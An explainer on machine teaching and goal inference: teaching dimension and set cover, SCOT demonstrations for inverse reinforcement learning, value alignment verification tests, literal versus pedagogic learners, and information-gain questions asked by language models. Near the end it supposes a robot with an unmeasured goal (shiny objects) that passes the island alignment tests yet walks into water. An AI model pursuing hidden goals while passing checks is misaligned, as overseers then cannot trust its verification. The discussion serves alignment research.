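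Near neighbours can make a simple rule hard to teach. Suppose there are 50 kinds of animal, and the candidates are the plain animal rule and 50 rules that each leave out one kind, such as "X if the sentence mentions an animal other than a duck". One duck sentence labelled Y is enough to teach the duck exception. But to teach the plain rule, the teacher has to show all 50 kinds of animal, because each example eliminates only one neighbour. If each kind appears in 1% of sentences, these 50 chosen sentences are still far fewer than the 685 random sentences needed earlier.

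The teaching dimension here is 50, one less than the number of candidates, which is the highest it can be. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension reaches this maximum, removing one particular candidate lowers it to 1. In this example, that candidate is the plain animal rule.

Other large sets of candidates are easy to teach. Suppose sentences have ten yes-or-no features, and a rule can require any combination of them to be present or absent. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, but a teacher can single out one with three conditions using five examples:

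- Two sentences with an X meet all three conditions and differ in the other seven features, which shows that those seven don't matter.
- Three sentences with a Y each differ from the first X sentence in just one of the required features, which shows that each condition is necessary.

Five letters can form only 32 patterns, so most of the information comes from the teacher's choice of sentences. A learner that chooses the sentences itself gets information only from the letters, and in the worst case it needs at least 16 letters to distinguish 59,049 rules.

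Goldman and Kearns also show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the *set cover* problem. Each example covers the rival rules it eliminates, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover every rival. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. But a greedy method that always adds the example eliminating the most remaining rivals gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

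### Demonstrations that fix a reward

A teacher can use the same method for reward functions, but even the best demonstrations can identify a reward only up to its equivalence class. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) aim to identify the class of rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal.

They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, with weights **w**. Let **μ**(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted totals of the features if the teacher takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. When the teacher takes *a* instead of an alternative *b*, an error-free demonstration implies that

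$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\mu}(s,a)-\boldsymbol{\mu}(s,b)\big)\ge 0.$$

Together, these inequalities for all states and alternatives define the equivalence class. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), chooses demonstrations that establish all of them:

1. Work out the optimal policy and its inequalities.
2. Remove any inequality that the others already imply.
3. Generate demonstrations from every starting state and note which of the remaining inequalities each one establishes.
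4. Keep adding the demonstration that establishes the most new inequalities until none are left.

In one example, a robot crosses a small grid of white cells with one grey cell. If the robot starts where it can avoid the grey cell without lengthening its trip, the demonstration shows only that grey is no better than white. If it starts in the far corner and takes a detour around the grey cell, that single demonstration establishes every inequality.

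Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids with eight features. It chose an average of 17 state-action pairs in about a second, and a learner trained on them picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining rewards. It took nearly three hours per grid and stopped after choosing about eight pairs, and the learner picked a wrong action in 18.6% of states.

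Volume is misleading here because showing two equally good actions in the same state forces their values to be exactly equal. The remaining rewards then form a flat set with zero volume, so the method stops even though many rewards still fit the demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum state an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/*e* for SCOT. For greedy methods, this figure normally describes how much a fixed number of choices covers compared with the best set of the same size. A greedy set that covers everything can be larger than the smallest such set by a logarithmic factor. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives a logarithmic guarantee for learners that copy actions without inferring a reward, where the teacher's problem is again equivalent to set cover.

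### A driving test for values

A person may also want to check whether a trained robot shares their goal. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents short tests for this, similar to a driving test. In the paper, a robot counts as aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's reward.

Suppose the robot maximises a reward built from the same features as the person's. It is certain to be aligned if its weights satisfy the inequalities above with > in place of ≥ whenever *a* is optimal for the person and *b* isn't. The strict version is needed because a robot that gives everything a reward of zero satisfies all the original inequalities but might do anything.

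In one example, a robot on an island gets 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each step on land and loses 50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to verify any such robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to walking around on land for longer, and whether it prefers walking on land to entering the water.

Watching the robot's actions can't give the same certainty, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Tests can still be short and accurate in more complicated settings. In a driving simulation with artificial human preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

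Several environments can help identify a reward or verify one. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments are enough to check approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.

### When the learner knows it is being taught

A learner can draw stronger conclusions if it assumes the teacher picked the examples to be helpful. In the case with 50 kinds of animal, a helpful teacher would show any exception first. If the first example is a bear with an X, the learner can conclude there is no exception, so it needs one example instead of 50. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) describes a formal version of this idea, in which the teacher and learner first set aside the rules that are easiest to teach, then the easiest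 of the rest, and so on.

If the assumption is false, the learner can make serious mistakes, because someone who picks sentences at random could easily show a bear first even if ducks are an exception.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this risk. A *literal* person just does the task, while a *pedagogic* person acts to inform a robot that takes their behaviour literally. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic.

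Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that walking on grass is allowed or forbidden. If it's allowed, a literal person is equally likely to choose grass or pavement, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it's fine. When someone takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain of it. If the person is actually literal and grass is allowed, they will take the pavement half the time, and the second robot will then be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

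Milli and Dragan prove that assuming too much teaching is the worse mistake. Let *V* be the payoff that the person and the robot share. Its first subscript describes the person and its second the robot, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$V_{\mathrm{PP}}\ge V_{\mathrm{PL}}\ge V_{\mathrm{LL}}\ge V_{\mathrm{LP}}.$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because the pedagogic person teaches the literal robot at least as well as the literal person does. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal never does worse than one that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic.

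According to this theory, the pedagogic robot should still do best when the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through grids where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some knew that another person would learn from their demonstration. Even on this group's demonstrations, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

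One reason may be that people differ in how they teach. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

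Brown and Niekum had more success with a learner that favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and informative. It learned a ball-sorting task from fewer demonstrations than a standard method needed. But SCOT had chosen those demonstrations to be informative, so the learner's assumption was correct. With human teachers, a literal learner, which doesn't assume that demonstrations were chosen to be informative, seems safer, and it still benefits when they are well chosen.

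### Questions from the learner

A learner that doesn't have a teacher can look for the most useful question. The standard measure is *expected information gain* (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(\text{goal})-\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,H(\text{goal}\mid q,a).$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is an answer and *H* is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. For *N* equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ *N*, or 4.32 bits for 20 goals. Suppose the answer to a question would be yes under *k* of the goals and no under the rest, and the person always answers correctly. Then

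$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=\log_2 N-\frac{k}{N}\log_2 k-\frac{N-k}{N}\log_2(N-k).$$

If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes for *k* of *N* equally likely goals, the expected information from asking it is largest when *k* is half of *N*, where it equals 1 bit. Questions that split 20 goals as evenly as possible reduce them to 10, 5, at most 3, at most 2, and then 1, so five questions are enough. Four can't always be enough, because they have only 16 possible patterns of answers. Asking about one goal at a time gives only 0.29 bits at first and can take 19 questions.

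The same measure shows why random demonstrations are so slow. If the animal and outdoor rules are equally likely, a sentence on which they disagree gives one bit. At *p* = 1%, only one random sentence in 100 does this on average, so the average random sentence gives 0.01 bits.

When answers can be wrong, a question's EIG depends on the error rate as well as on how evenly the question splits the goals. The EIG also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty about it that would remain if the learner knew the goal. For a yes-or-no question that splits the goals evenly, a 10% error rate reduces the gain from 1 bit to 0.53, so the learner needs roughly twice as many questions.

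*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with made-up figures from the game 20 Questions, in which the player has to guess a famous man. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal splits the answers fairly evenly, with 0.89 bits of uncertainty. But 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who he was, so the question reveals almost nothing about his identity. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits.

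### Language models that select their questions

Language models rarely ask for clarification unprompted, and the questions they do write aren't always the most informative. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a model generate a sample of possible solutions and several questions. They work out the answer to each question under each solution, then ask the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly.

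This was tested on programming tasks, where each yes-or-no question asked whether a proposed test case was correct. The benchmark's reference program gave the answers, so they were always right.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy with no questions | After four unselected questions | After four selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | about 44% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | about 70% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
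| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | about 32% | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | about 36% | 62.9% | 75.3% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selection helps more capable models less. That is true on HumanEval, but on the harder APPS tasks, GPT-4o-mini gained more from selection than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Some of the improvement may come from seeing worked examples, which could help even when the task is unambiguous.

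Choudhury and colleagues tested the full EIG, which allows for uncertain answers, on 20 Questions. Across six models and three categories, it raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for its next question. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
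| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Highest EIG | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Highest EIG, with unfiltered candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

For the last row, the researchers used the model's own guesses as the candidates, without removing those that contradicted earlier answers. Models often make such contradictory guesses, and they become too confident in a few of their guesses. Calculating the best question helps little if the list of candidates is wrong.

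The form of the question matters too. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants a program to blur every face in her photos except her own. Her one example also fits "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". The paper's tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo on which these programs would give different results, and asks her who should stay unblurred. Each multiple-choice answer eliminates a similar share of the candidate programs.

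Many earlier methods ask the user to label inputs from a fixed set, so they can't separate two programs that agree on every input in that set. In tests on four kinds of task, Socrates always found the intended program, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the benchmarks. Users also answered its questions 38% more accurately.

Other researchers use information gain to train models or decide when they should ask questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a question a higher reward if the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. *CLAIM* (2026) builds training data from the questions that most reduce disagreement among several models' answers. The agents in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) ask only when they expect the answer to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal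 and help them use their tools.

### Neighbours that nobody thought of

Someone can choose a separating example on purpose only if they have thought of both rules. A person who wants the animal rule may never think of the rule about outdoor places, and so may show the learner twenty typical sentences about ducks on ponds and judges in courtrooms, all of which fit both rules.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) measured how often ordinary tests miss such a distinction. Each of 40 programming tasks left one decision open, such as whether counting starts from zero or one. Language models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that separated the two readings.

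Mitsui uses a model to list the open decisions and to write, for each one, two throwaway programs that should differ only on that decision. If the programs give different results on some input, the user chooses between the results. This method produced a separating input for 92.5% of the decisions. The two programs sometimes differed in another way, so the method correctly captured the intended decision for 85% with one model and 90% with the other.

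The method depends on naming the right decision. When Mitsui had a model review the requirements for open questions, the model found the planted decision in all 30 reviews. But it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the planted decision, so a user would have to consider many others too.

If the intended goal isn't among the learner's candidates, its questions can make matters worse. An input on which all the candidates agree has no expected information gain, so the learner never asks about it. Mitsui reports that Richter and Papadakis found that after one round of clarification, models settled on a single wrong reading in 37% to 77% of the altered exercises, more often than before.

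Efficient questions can also hide the fact that the true goal is missing from the learner's candidates. Suppose the learner has 16 candidates and asks four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the candidates that remain. Every possible pattern of answers then fits exactly one candidate, so the learner ends up with a goal that fits every answer and has no sign that the true one is missing.

The tests of a robot's values have the same weakness, and Brown and colleagues say that their biggest assumption is shared features. A robot that also cares about shiny objects could pass both island questions and still walk into the water to reach one.

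Random demonstrations avoid this problem because nobody has to know the neighbour in advance. Once chosen examples have left the learner with one rule, the learner can compare that rule's predictions with an error-free demonstrator's letters on new sentences drawn at random from the source. If the rule is wrong on at least 1% of the source, 299 checks have at least a 95% chance of revealing an error, even if nobody has thought of the right rule.
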